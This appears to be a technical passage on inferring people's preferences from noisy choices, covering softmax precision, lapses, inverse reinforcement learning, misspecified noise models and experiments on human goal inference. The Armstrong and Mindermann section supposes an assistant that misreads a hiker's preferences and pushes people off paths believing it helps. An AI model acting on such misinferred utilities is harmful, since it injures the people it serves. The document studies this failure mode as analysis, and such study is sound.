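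Learning errors can also distort a predicted accident rate. Suppose an agent with α = 2 estimates the gap with a random error whose standard deviation is 1.5. At a true gap of 1, it picks the worse action 28% of the time. A modeller who assumes the agent knows the true gap would fit α = 0.93. At a gap of 10, the fitted model predicts a slip about once in 11,000 exposures, but the agent slips about once in 5 million.

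In this example the fitted model exaggerates the danger. It would understate the danger if learning errors grew with the size of the outcome, since a wider gap would then come with a larger error. Learning errors can also persist, so an agent that has learned to underestimate a hazard may step towards it repeatedly until experience corrects the estimate. A severe enough accident leaves no chance to correct it.

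Exploration may explain some human and animal lapses, which experimenters usually attribute to inattention or clumsy movements. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues, 2021) studied rats making decisions from sights and sounds. When the experimenters changed the size or probability of the reward for one action, only the lapses associated with that action changed. This is consistent with rats sometimes trying an action because they are unsure what it is worth. General inattention would not obviously explain why only those lapses changed.

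*Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* found that two monkeys lapsed more in sessions where the last reward had more influence on their next choice, with a correlation of 0.44 over 147 sessions. If tiredness or disengagement had caused the lapses, the monkeys should have learned less in those sessions. *Pupil dilation and response slowing distinguish deliberate explorative choices* found that people's plainly disadvantageous choices came with slower responses and changes in pupil size, even when every preceding choice had won. The slower responses suggest deliberation, but they are indirect evidence of what people were trying to do.

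These causes can look the same in ordinary choices but imply very different error rates in dangerous ones. Suppose someone picks the worse of two actions 3% of the time at a gap of 2. The table gives the slip probability at a gap of 10 if one cause accounts for all those errors.

| Cause of the errors | Slip probability at a gap of 10 |
|---|---|
| Softmax choice | 3 in 100 million |
| Learning errors of fixed size, normally distributed | 3 in 10²¹ |
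| Learning errors that grow in proportion to the gap | 3% |
| Inattention, regardless of the gap | 3% |
| Exploration, with a hazard the person already understands | close to zero |

A person who explores and doesn't yet understand the hazard is worse off, because the uncertainty that makes an action worth trying may also hide the danger. Fitting α to the errors at a gap of 2 gives 1.74 in every row, so we can't tell from that value which row applies.

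### Checking a fitted precision

Wilson and Collins (2019) give a beginner's guide to avoiding such mistakes in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. A standard check is parameter recovery, in which the modeller chooses parameter values, simulates choices from them, fits the model to those choices and checks whether the fit recovers the original values. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models* describes this as a test of the fitting method under ideal conditions, because the fitted model also produced the data.

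Modellers usually report the correlation between the original and recovered values. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*, a guide to a model of how people accumulate evidence before deciding, gives the usual thresholds of 0.75 for a good correlation and 0.90 for an excellent one. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reports high correlations for all seven parameters of its learning model, based on 200 simulated agents making 200 choices each.

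Fitted α can correlate strongly with true α and still leave the risk of an accident very uncertain. For 200 softmax choices between two actions at α = 1 and a gap of 1, the standard error of the fitted α is about 0.16. If the simulated agents' true α values have a standard deviation of 0.4 around 1, the correlation is above 0.9. Yet the 95% interval for an agent with α = 1 runs from about 0.69 to 1.31. At a gap of 10, the slip probability is 0.1% for α = 0.69 and 0.0002% for α = 1.31, about 500 times lower.

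Widening the gap reduces the standard error only until αΔ reaches about 2.4, which for this agent means a gap of 2.4 and an error rate of 8%. With the same 200 choices, the standard error then falls to about 0.11. At much wider gaps, the agent makes too few mistakes for the modeller to learn much from them.

Recovery also can't detect a cause of error that the model leaves out. To test for one, the modeller can simulate choices from a rival model, such as one with lapses or learning errors, and check whether the fitting procedure identifies the model that produced them. The experiment also needs to include decisions for which the models make different predictions. Changing the payoff of a single action, as Pisupati and colleagues did, helps to separate exploration from inattention, and testing the same person at several gaps helps to separate both from softmax choice. If every decision has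 the same gap, softmax choice and a constant lapse rate can fit the data equally well.

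## What one dangerous step says about utilities

In most of the experiments above, the researchers set the payoffs and measured the errors. Someone who watches a stranger step off a path doesn't know the stranger's payoffs, and has to work out from the step whether the stranger slipped or wanted to go there.

If the stranger follows the softmax rule, the observer can use Bayes' rule. They start with a prior probability for each combination of utilities U and precision α. They multiply it by the softmax probability of each choice they saw, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

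P(U, α | choices) ∝ P(U, α) × P(a₁ | s₁, U, α) × P(a₂ | s₂, U, α) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Evans and colleagues use the same rule with more unknowns, including the agent's beliefs, how steeply it discounts the future and how far ahead it plans.

### One step, two explanations

Suppose the observer knows that α is 1 and assigns 99% probability to "the hazard is bad", with a gap Δ of 5, and 1% to "the hazard is mildly liked", with a gap of −1. The agent then steps into the hazard.

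The softmax probability of that step is 0.0067 if the hazard is bad and 0.731 if the agent likes it. Multiplying by the priors gives

- bad: 0.99 × 0.0067 = 0.0066
- liked: 0.01 × 0.731 = 0.0073

so the probability of "liked" is 0.0073 ÷ (0.0073 + 0.0066), or about 52%. A single step has raised it from 1% to more than half, because the step is 109 times as probable for an agent that likes the hazard.

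Now suppose the observer doesn't know α and thinks it equally likely to be 0.1 or 1. There are four combinations to consider.

| Hazard | α | Prior | Probability of the step | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1 | 49.5% | 0.0067 | 1.7% |
| Bad | 0.1 | 49.5% | 0.378 | 95.1% |
| Liked | 1 | 0.5% | 0.731 | 1.9% |
| Liked | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.525 | 1.3% |

The probability that the agent likes the hazard rises only to about 3%. The observer mostly learns that the agent is careless, since a careless agent steps into a bad hazard 38% of the time.

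Suppose the same observer had watched the agent pass the hazard safely 20 times before the dangerous step. The probability of this sequence is 0.9933²⁰ × 0.0067, or 0.0059, for a careful agent (α = 1) that dislikes the hazard, and 0.00003 for a careless one that dislikes it. For an agent that likes the hazard, it is about 3 in a trillion if the agent is careful and 2 in 10 million if it is careless. The probability that the agent likes the hazard falls to about 3 in 10 million, and the observer is 99.5% sure that a careful agent has made a rare slip.

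The safe passes are evidence that the agent neither likes where the dangerous step leads nor acts carelessly. With α known to be 1, four safe passes outweigh one dangerous step. Their order doesn't matter, because the formula multiplies their probabilities, as long as the agent's utilities stay the same throughout. Someone who decided only this morning to see the bottom of the hill would also have a long record of safe passes, made before their utilities changed.

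Repeated steps have the opposite effect, but how quickly they change the observer's belief depends on the assumed noise. If α is known to be 1, a second step in a row raises the probability of "liked" to 99%. If α may be 0.1, two steps in a row raise it only to 5%, and ten raise it to 89%.

The noise assumption matters even more when the hazard is severe. Suppose the gap for "bad" is 20, close to that of the steep hill, and α is known to be 1. The probability of a slip is then about 2 in a billion, so one step makes "liked" 3.6 million times as probable as "bad". An observer who thinks the fall is worse therefore becomes more certain, after seeing the step, that the agent wanted to fall.

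This certainty depends on the extreme tail of the softmax formula, which ordinary choices provide little evidence about. If the observer assumes that the agent picks at random between its two actions on one decision in a hundred, the probability of "liked" drops from near certainty to 60%. With a gap of 5, the same assumption lowers it from 52% to 39%. Before drawing conclusions from one terrible accident, an observer should therefore consider how often people do such things without meaning to.

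### Careless or indifferent

In the example with unknown α, the observer ended up 95% sure that the agent was careless (α = 0.1) and disliked the hazard, with a utility gap of 5. But an agent with an α of 1 and a gap of 0.5 would behave the same way, so the agent might instead be careful and barely mind the hazard. The observer excluded this possibility by fixing the gaps in advance.

An agent's choice probabilities depend only on the product of α and its utilities, so an agent with α = 0.1 that dislikes a hazard by 50 steps into it as often as one with α = 10 that dislikes it by 0.5. If all the first agent's other utilities are also 100 times the second's, no amount of observation can distinguish the first agent, which has stronger preferences but is less careful, from the second.

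Ratios of utilities are easier to learn than absolute utilities. Suppose the log odds against stepping off are 5, and the log odds against a detour that wastes a minute are 0.5. The fall is then ten times as bad for this agent as the wasted minute, whatever α is. To convert this into absolute units, the observer needs to know from another source how much the agent minds losing a minute.

The missing scale matters most when someone compares people. An observer who assumes α = 1 for both of the agents above will conclude that each dislikes the hazard by 5. If there is one guard rail to install, the observer will see no reason to favour either, although the careless agent's average loss is 100 times as large. (This assumes that the utilities of different people are comparable in the first place.)

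The same ambiguity affects the exercise in which the reader picks utilities that bring the hiker to a particular hill square. That square lies diagonally below the start, and a hiker who liked the hill but disliked walking would take the square directly below the start instead. The solution by Evans and colleagues therefore makes the hill attractive and each move pleasant.

The solution leaves α at 1000, but increasing the noise alone would also produce some visits. With α = 0 and no time limit, the hiker moves at random and ends on that square in about one hike in five. An occasional visit could therefore come from noise or from liking the square, but a hiker who ends there on most hikes probably likes it.

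### What unlimited observation can reveal

A softmax agent's mistakes show how much it prefers one action to another, because it makes larger mistakes less often. If it steps off the path 0.67% of the time, αΔ is 5. An agent that always chose the best action would never step off, which would show only that it prefers the path.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, ask how much of an agent's utility function an observer could recover from perfect knowledge of its behaviour. They study entropy-regularised planners and assume that the observer knows α, the environment and the agent's discount factor γ. Even then, the observer can choose any value V for each state and find exactly one set of utilities that reproduces the behaviour:

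U(s, a) = (1/α) × ln P(a) + V(s) − γ × average of V(s′)

Here P(a) is the observed probability of action a in state s. Behaviour alone isn't enough to determine the utilities. A world with 20 states and 4 actions in each has 80 unknown utilities. The four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour gives only 60 independent numbers, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom.

The free values determine whether the agent dislikes the fall itself or what comes after it. The table gives three explanations for why an agent with α = 1 and no discounting might step off a path 0.67% of the time, and what each predicts if a rescuer starts carrying the agent straight back to the path after every fall.

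| Value of being at the bottom, compared with the path | Utility of the fall itself, compared with a step along the path | Chance of stepping off once there is a rescuer |
|---|---|---|
| The same | −5 | 0.67% |
| 5 lower | 0 | 50% |
| 10 lower | +5 | 99.3% |

In the last row, the agent enjoys falling but hates being at the bottom. Without the rescuer, all three agents behave identically. Any row is enough to predict behaviour on the present path, but an observer who plans to change the path needs to know which row is correct.

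Watching the agent in a second environment can settle this. Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or sometimes under two different discount factors, determines its utilities up to a constant. But if the environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the utilities.

One environment can be enough to infer an agent's utilities if the agent has a fixed deadline and sufficiently varied possible routes, its utilities don't change over time, and the observer knows the final reward in each state. The observer can then learn from how the agent's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches.

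A walker that must move up, down, left or right at every step alternates between black and white squares, as on a chessboard. Adding 1 to the utility of each black square and subtracting 1 from each white one therefore changes the total of every walk of a given length from the same square by the same amount. The walker's choices stay the same, so the observer can't tell the two sets of utilities apart. Letting the walker stand still on its starting square solves the problem, as long as it can reach every square and the deadline is long enough.

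*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends these results to continuous states and actions. It finds that, for a fixed environment, two kinds of change to the utilities cannot be detected from behaviour. One affects only situations that never arise. The other, called potential shaping, adds an amount for being in one state and subtracts a matching amount for the state that follows, as in the table above.

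Cao and colleagues also note that many reward inference methods in effect assume V is the same everywhere, which treats the agent as short-sighted. Such a method would lead to the first row of the table, attributing the whole loss of 5 to the fall.

These theorems assume that the observer knows the exact choice probabilities. In practice, the observer has to estimate them, and estimating a slip probability of 0.67% with a standard error of one fifth of its value takes about 3,700 exposures, so a single dangerous step gives almost no information about the size of the utility gap.

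### Any utilities can fit any behaviour

So far, the observer has assumed that the agent follows the softmax rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use "planner" to mean any rule, however irrational, that turns utilities into behaviour, and ask whether an observer can infer both the planner and the utilities from behaviour.

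Without further assumptions, an observer can't infer an agent's utilities from one dangerous step. Any behaviour is compatible with any utilities, because the agent's planner could ignore the utilities and always produce that behaviour.

Suppose a hiker walks along the edge for a hundred days and steps off once. Here are four explanations.

| Planner | Utilities |
|---|---|
| Softmax with positive α | The hiker dislikes the hill |
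| Softmax with negative α, which favours worse actions | The hiker likes the hill |
| A fixed list of moves, followed whatever the utilities | Everything is worth 0 |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate utility | Each move the hiker made is worth 1 and every other move 0 |

The first two always predict the same choice probabilities, because changing the signs of both α and the utilities leaves their product unchanged. The third hiker doesn't care about falling, and the fourth stepped off because they wanted to. A second environment helped Cao and colleagues, but it doesn't help here, because an unrestricted planner could do anything in the new environment.

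A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the utilities. Their argument that this fails has three steps:

1. Any explanation that fits can be run to produce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines turn that program into the fixed list of moves with zero utilities, or into the fourth explanation. These explanations are therefore close to the shortest possible.
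3. A reasonable account of a person needs more information, such as how strongly each bias affects them in each situation. It is therefore probably longer.

The first two steps depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct explanation is a single character. The third is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that human biases take a lot of detail to describe, that people disagree about what is rational, and that people have long failed to find a simple theory of human rationality.

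The problem with signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Simplicity can barely distinguish a person who hates the hill from one who loves it and always acts against their own wishes, because reversing both the planner and the utilities takes only a few extra lines. An assistant that relied on simplicity alone could push people off paths, believing it was helping them. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result that, when the utilities are completely unknown, any policy the assistant follows could lose at least half as much as the worst possible mistake.

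They conclude that observers need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or how rational they are that can't be derived from behaviour alone. People often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. An observer who asks the hiker whether they meant to fall still has to assume that the answer reflects what the hiker values, and people's judgements of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions.

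Suppose an observer assumes only that, when the hiker faces the same two actions repeatedly, they take the better one more often. A hundred safe passes and one dangerous step are then strong evidence that the hiker prefers the path. This assumption can fail, as it does for the smoker who wants to quit, but it is much weaker than the softmax rule. Estimating how much the hiker dislikes the hill requires a stronger assumption about how the error rate depends on the difference in expected utility between the two actions.

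### When the assumed planner is wrong

Any such assumption may be false. Skalse and Abate study this problem formally in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers it together with the problem of utilities that behaviour can't determine. Simple calculations show that some wrong assumptions do much more harm than others.

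The mildest mistake is assuming the wrong α. If the agent's α is 2 and the observer assumes 1, every inferred utility gap is twice its true size. The order of the actions and the ratios between the gaps are still right, so a planner that maximises the inferred utilities makes the right choices. The mistake matters only if the observer compares these utilities with something measured separately, such as money or another person's utilities.

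Assuming the wrong kind of noise is a more serious mistake. Suppose the agent takes any given dangerous action by mistake 0.5% of the time, however bad the action is. An observer who assumes softmax choice with α = 1 infers a utility gap of ln(0.995 ÷ 0.005), or about 5.3, for every hazard. The observer therefore judges a puddle with a true gap of 1 to be as bad as a cliff with a true gap of 1,000. A robot that relied on these estimates would let a hiker fall off the cliff once to keep the hiker from stepping into two puddles.

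In this example, a small difference in behaviour causes a large error in the inferred utilities. A softmax agent with α = 1 and a gap of 1,000 would almost never step off the cliff, so the lapses change only one decision in 200. But they make the observer underestimate the gap by about 995. The inferred gap is ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ α, where p is the observed slip probability, so it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Inference is therefore most sensitive to small changes in behaviour when the hazard is severe, which is also when an observer most needs it to be right.

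The observer can also be wrong about how far ahead the agent plans. In an example from Evans and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between a machine that gives chocolate and one it has never tried. It believes the second machine has a 30% chance of always giving champagne, worth 20, and otherwise gives nothing. The agent chooses chocolate first.

With n choices to make, a perfect planner would start with chocolate only if it were worth more than 6n ÷ (0.3n + 0.7). That is 9.2 for two choices and 16.2 for ten, because finding out about the champagne is more useful when more choices remain. An agent that considers only its next choice picks chocolate if it is worth more than 6. If chocolate is worth 7 to this agent, it will pick chocolate, and an observer who assumes perfect planning over ten choices will infer a value of at least 16.2. Evans and colleagues find the same pattern in their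 program, where the model that assumes perfect planning infers a higher utility for chocolate as the number of choices grows. A model that allows for short-sighted agents can instead attribute the choice to short-sightedness.

### When a more cautious person seems to take more risks

Softmax inference can also go wrong when the observer wants to know how much someone dislikes risk. Economists often describe this with a single number, ω, and give an amount of money m the utility

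u(m) = m^(1−ω) ÷ (1 − ω)

or ln(m) when ω = 1. At ω = 0, the person cares only about the average payoff. As ω rises, extra money adds less and less to their utility, so they become less willing to gamble.

*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015), a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in revised form in 2018, considers a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. Someone who always takes the better option gambles only if their ω is below about 0.19. The table shows the softmax rule's predictions with α = 1 and, in the last column, those of an alternative model.

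| ω | Expected utility of the sure $5 minus that of the gamble | Chance of gambling, softmax | Chance of gambling, random parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.90 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 25% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 1.27 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 44% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 48% | 0.005% |

Under the softmax rule, the chance of gambling falls as ω rises to about 0.75, then increases again, so the model predicts that an extremely cautious person will gamble almost half the time. At ω = 10, the utility formula gives $1 a value of −0.11 and both $5 and $60 values very close to 0. The sure $5 beats the gamble by a large margin compared with the other utility differences among the payoffs, but that margin is only 0.10, so a softmax chooser with α = 1 chooses almost at random. Precision and utility scale are again confounded, because raising ω also shrinks the units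 in which the formula measures utility.

As a result, an observer who sees someone gamble 33% of the time can't tell whether their ω is 0.32 or 2. With α = 1, no value of ω fits someone who gambles only 5% of the time, and the best fit is a moderate 0.75. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that for this family of utilities and every pair of gambles in which one is clearly riskier, the predicted chance of taking the riskier one rises with ω once ω is large enough. The result also holds for other independent, identically distributed errors added to the utilities, including normal ones. Multiplying all the payoffs by a large enough number makes the rise start at a lower ω, close to the value at which the person is indifferent between the gambles.

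In this example, rescaling each person's utilities so that $1 is worth 0 and $60 is worth 1 would remove the anomaly. Apesteguia and Ballester report that contextual utility, a correction of this kind by Nathaniel Wilcox, doesn't solve the problem for gambles with more than three outcomes. They recommend a random parameter model instead, in which noise makes the person's ω slightly higher or lower than usual on each occasion, and the person takes the best option for that value. A higher usual ω then always means a lower chance of gambling, as in the last column of the table.

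From the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment, the standard model estimated an average ω of 0.66, and the random parameter model 0.75. For the most cautious people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but nobody knows these people's true ω, so we can't tell from this comparison which model is more accurate. The same anomaly can affect estimates of how much people dislike waiting, but there the two models gave almost identical results, 0.27 and 0.26.

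The random parameter model is a poor replacement for softmax when the observer wants to explain slips. The model gives stepping off a path zero probability if doing so is worse than staying on it at every level of risk aversion. A single slip would rule out the model in that case, just as it rules out a perfect chooser who dislikes the hazard.

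## Tests of inference when the noise model is wrong

An observer with the wrong noise model can badly misjudge what someone wants. To find out when this happens, experimenters compare the observer's conclusions with what the person actually wants or, if nobody knows that, with what other people conclude from the same behaviour.

### Guessing a goal from a path

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people films of a small circle moving through a maze with three possible goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The experimenters told participants that the circle was an intelligent alien, stopped each film partway and asked how likely each goal was.

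They then compared the ratings with four models of an observer. In all four, the alien chooses its moves by the softmax rule, and each step carries a small penalty. The models differ in what, besides softmax noise, might explain an indirect path. In a second experiment, 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point.

| What the model allows for | Correlation, current goal | Best-fitting α | Correlation, earlier goal | Best-fitting α |
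|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| A fixed goal and perhaps one stop on the way | 0.93 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Only the latest move | 0.96 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 2.5 |

The first model can explain a detour only as noise, so it fits the ratings best when its precision, α, is low. If each step has a penalty of 1, a move that adds two steps is 0.37 times as likely as the best move at α = 0.5, but 0.018 times as likely at α = 2.

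The fixed-goal model fails on one film in which the alien walks around a wall that has a gap. The gap would have been a short cut to B, so the alien seems to be heading for A. It then turns clearly towards B. People switched their answer to B at once, but the model still favoured A because it treated the turn as another random move.

The fitted precision, α, describes how much noise the participants expected in the alien's actions. In the goal-change model, α fell from 2.0 to 0.5 between the two experiments, although both used paths from the same set. Baker and colleagues suggest two reasons. The second set of instructions mentioned that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go, and judging an earlier goal may be harder. The fitted α may therefore include the participants' own uncertainty.

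In a third experiment, 23 people watched an alien reach the same goal up to four times and predicted its route from a new starting point. When the alien repeatedly took a detour through the same square, people inferred that it wanted to visit that square and predicted another detour. The model that allowed a stop on the way had a correlation of 0.96 with their predictions. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route and had a correlation of −0.03. The goal-change model had a correlation of only 0.54, because it treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal and predicted more such changes.

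The participants were small groups from one university, and the correlations measure agreement with their answers. The experimenters drew the aliens' paths, so the aliens had no real goals to check anyone's answers against.

### Sweets and electric shocks

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested how people infer preferences from choices that don't involve paths. They gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing which of several bags of sweets someone had chosen. The students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked sweet X. Choosing a bag with only X over four bags that each hold one other sweet is strong evidence, while choosing a bag with X and three other sweets over a bag with one sweet is weak evidence, because the person may just have wanted more sweets. For about half the students,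 the cards showed sets of electric shocks instead, and these students judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

The model observer adds up the utilities of the items in each bag, assumes softmax choice and applies Bayes' rule. Its ordering had a rank correlation with the students' average ordering of 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, with no parameters fitted to their answers.

Jern and colleagues then replaced the softmax rule with normal errors, and the correlations barely changed, to 0.97 and 0.90. A rule in which the probability of a choice rises linearly with its utility gave 0.96 and 0.71. The cards thus provide good evidence that people infer preferences from choices, but almost none about which noise model they assume. Softmax and normal noise differ enormously only at wide gaps in utility, which an ordering of everyday choices doesn't test.

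Students also agreed less about the shocks than about the sweets. The average correlation between one student's ordering and the group's was 0.76 for shocks and 0.90 for sweets. The researchers analysed the shock orderings of 39 students. For 21 of these students, a rule based on a single feature of the choice fitted better than the Bayesian model, though the feature varied from student to student. A choice between bad outcomes is closer to the situation of someone beside a hazard, so the weaker result for shocks matters more here than the result for sweets.

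In another experiment, Jern and colleagues tested whether observers expect noise in other people's choices. Thirty people compared pairs of choices, such as one person who picked X once and another who made the same choice several times. If people always take the best option, the repetitions add no information. If they choose by the softmax rule with α = 1, and X is equally likely to be 1 better or 1 worse than the alternative, one choice of X makes it 73% likely that X is better, and three choices make it 95% likely. Participants treated the repeated choice as stronger evidence, and in all eight pairs their average judgement leaned the way noisy choice predicts.

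*A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* summarises evidence that children recognise by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own. Preschool children infer what someone likes when that person's choices differ from what random sampling would produce. *The Child as Econometrician* explains several of these findings with a Bayesian model of preference inference.

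An observer can also treat the noise level as unknown. In *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness*, the modelled observer estimates another person's sensitivity to delay, effort or risk together with the temperature of their choices. This protects against a wrong guess about α, but the observer still assumes the errors follow the softmax rule.

### Putting off work until the last day

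An observer who allows only for random noise can badly misread errors that recur in the same direction. In a textbook example from Evans and colleagues, a person has ten days to finish a task. Doing the work loses 1 unit of utility. The observer doesn't know the reward, which is between 0.5 and 8 and shrinks by 0.1 for each day of delay. The person waits eight times and then does the work at the last opportunity.

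A procrastinator in this program divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 2 and a reward of 4, working today is worth −1 + 4/3, or 0.33. Working tomorrow seems better, at −1/3 + 3.9/5, or 0.45, so the person waits, intending to work the next day. Waiting seems better every day until the last one, when the reward has shrunk to 3.2 and working is worth −1 + 3.2/3, or 0.07, slightly more than giving up.

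The program compares two observers. One assumes softmax choice with no such discounting, and the other also allows for procrastinators. With two days left, the first is almost certain that the reward is worth less than the work, and gives only a 0.005 probability that the person will do the task at the last minute. The second gives about 0.2. Its estimate is no higher because the person might lack this bias and not care about the task, or might discount so steeply that they won't do it even on the last day.

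When the person does the work after all, the first observer abruptly concludes that the reward is large and that the person is extremely noisy. A rough calculation shows why. If the reward is 4 and the person doesn't discount, each delay loses about 0.1. At α = 10, the person would wait on 27% of days, and the probability of eight delays in a row would be about 3 in 100,000. At α = 1, it would be about 1 in 400, which makes the delays nearly 100 times as likely.

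The mistake would be serious if the first observer used the same α to predict accidents. At α = 0.1, the lowest value in the program, someone on a path with a gap of 5 would step off in 38% of exposures. The observer could therefore conclude from a person's delayed paperwork that they would be a danger to themselves on a mountain.

The exact probabilities depend on the chosen priors, and the textbook compares them only with everyday intuition.

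### Temptation or a mistake?

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans and colleagues checked such intuitions against people's judgements. Their grid contains a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One walker takes the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts. Under the model, the first walker either makes very noisy choices or failed to foresee the temptation. The second must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them from close by.

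In the first experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker preferred the café, and then saw one of these walks. They rated four explanations for the walk. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for the first walker and avoiding temptation for the second. The four explanations came from the most common answers in a pilot study and did not include random error.

In the second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing what the walker preferred or knew. They now mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, the walker might not have known about the nearer doughnut shop, or might have liked the other branch better. Few answers fell outside the model's three kinds of explanation, so people seldom needed anything like a random slip to explain an odd route.

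In the third experiment, fifty people saw a walker eat doughnuts twice and reach the café once, by the route that avoids temptation. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so. Without time inconsistency, the model inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

The human result is weaker than it looks. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 percentage points around the 54%, which includes an even split. People clearly didn't just count visits, or most would have chosen doughnuts by a wide margin, but they didn't agree on the café either. The walker was also imaginary, so matching human judgement shows only that the model's conclusions are plausible, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard.

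### When the experimenter knows the answer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people so that they would know what those people wanted. They point out that an experimenter who wants to check inferences about real people first has to infer what those people want, which brings back the original problem. Each simulated person deviates from perfect planning in one way. Some choose by the softmax rule, some are too optimistic or overestimate their control over events, and others look only a few steps ahead or care mainly about the best moment of an experience.

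The first tests used 20 small random worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible sets of utilities. An observer with the correct model of the person watched up to 30 actions and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true utilities, so lower is better.

Every kind of irrationality except a distorted perception of gains and losses led, at some strength, to better inference than perfect rationality did. Strong optimism and softmax choice with α = 10 were among the best. A second test in a grid world and a test with simulated drivers gave similar results. In one driving example, a far-sighted driver takes the same path whatever speed they prefer, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they prefer to go fast.

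Near a hazard, a person's choices reveal the size of the gap in value between the safe and dangerous steps only if the person sometimes slips. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and the person chooses by softmax. At α = 1, each decision provides 0.13 bits of information on average, where 1 bit would settle the question. At α = 0.1 this falls to 0.007 bits, because the person chooses almost at random whichever gap is correct. At α = 10 it is only 0.00002 bits, because the person almost never slips.

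The comparison with rational people is biased toward the irrational ones, because it uses the strength of each irrationality that turned out to work best. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones. The result shows that errors can be informative to an observer who understands them.

Chan and colleagues found that an observer who treats a systematically biased person as merely noisy can end up with a higher log loss than one who keeps the prior. For example, someone might prefer the café but give in to doughnuts on every visit. The observer starts with even odds on which one the person prefers, a log loss of 0.69, and assumes softmax choice with α = 1 and a utility gap of 1 between the two options. After ten visits, the observer gives the truth a probability of 0.000045, for a log loss of 10. Each further visit adds about 1 to the loss.

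An observer who assumes the right kind of noise but the wrong level can also be misled. In the next table, the observer again infers from ten choices which of two options a softmax chooser prefers by a gap of 1. The figures are averages calculated from the softmax formula.

| True α | α the observer assumes | Average log loss (0.69 without watching) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
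| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.22 |

An observer who assumes too much noise learns slowly but still gains from watching, while one who assumes too little treats chance runs as strong evidence and does worse than someone who never looked. If an observer can't estimate α, setting it too low is the safer mistake in this example.

Chan and colleagues also report some evidence that an observer who assumes the right type of irrationality, but the wrong strength, still does better than one who assumes only noise. This is encouraging, because an observer is unlikely to know the exact strength of a person's bias. However, all the evidence comes from simulated people with one known flaw, and real people combine several.

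### Noise in comparisons

Observers often learn from choices between two options, such as the ratings that developers use to train language models. If raters follow the softmax rule, the log odds of their answers equal α times the difference in quality between the options, but raters can also press the wrong button, which breaks this relation.

*How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making*, a study of choices that trade money against pain, includes both kinds of error. If a softmax chooser would pick an option with probability P₀, the observed probability is

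P = (1 − ε) × P₀ + ε × (1 − P₀)

where ε is the chance that a person does the opposite of what they intended, through inattention for example. In the terms used here, ε is a lapse rate.

Suppose α = 1 and ε = 0.02, and an observer's model omits ε. If one answer is better than another by 2, raters pick the worse one 13.4% of the time, and the observer infers a gap of 1.9, which is close. If the gap is 10, they pick the worse one 2% of the time, nearly always because of a lapse, and the observer infers a gap of only 3.9. As with the puddle and the cliff, the observer underestimates how bad the worst option is, so a reward scale learned this way would penalize the worst answers too little.

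Comparing similar options reduces the problem. If four other answers lie between the best and the worst, with neighboring answers 2 apart, the observer can add five estimates of about 1.9 and get 9.3, instead of the 3.9 from comparing the best and worst directly. This works because lapses barely distort a comparison in which ordinary errors are already common. The method assumes that the differences add up, as they do under the softmax rule.

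A shared bias is harder to remove. Suppose raters prefer the longer of two equally good answers as if it were better by 1. The observer's estimate of that false advantage has a standard error of about 0.23 after 100 comparisons and about 0.023 after 10,000, so the extra ratings make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

### Telling a slip from a bias

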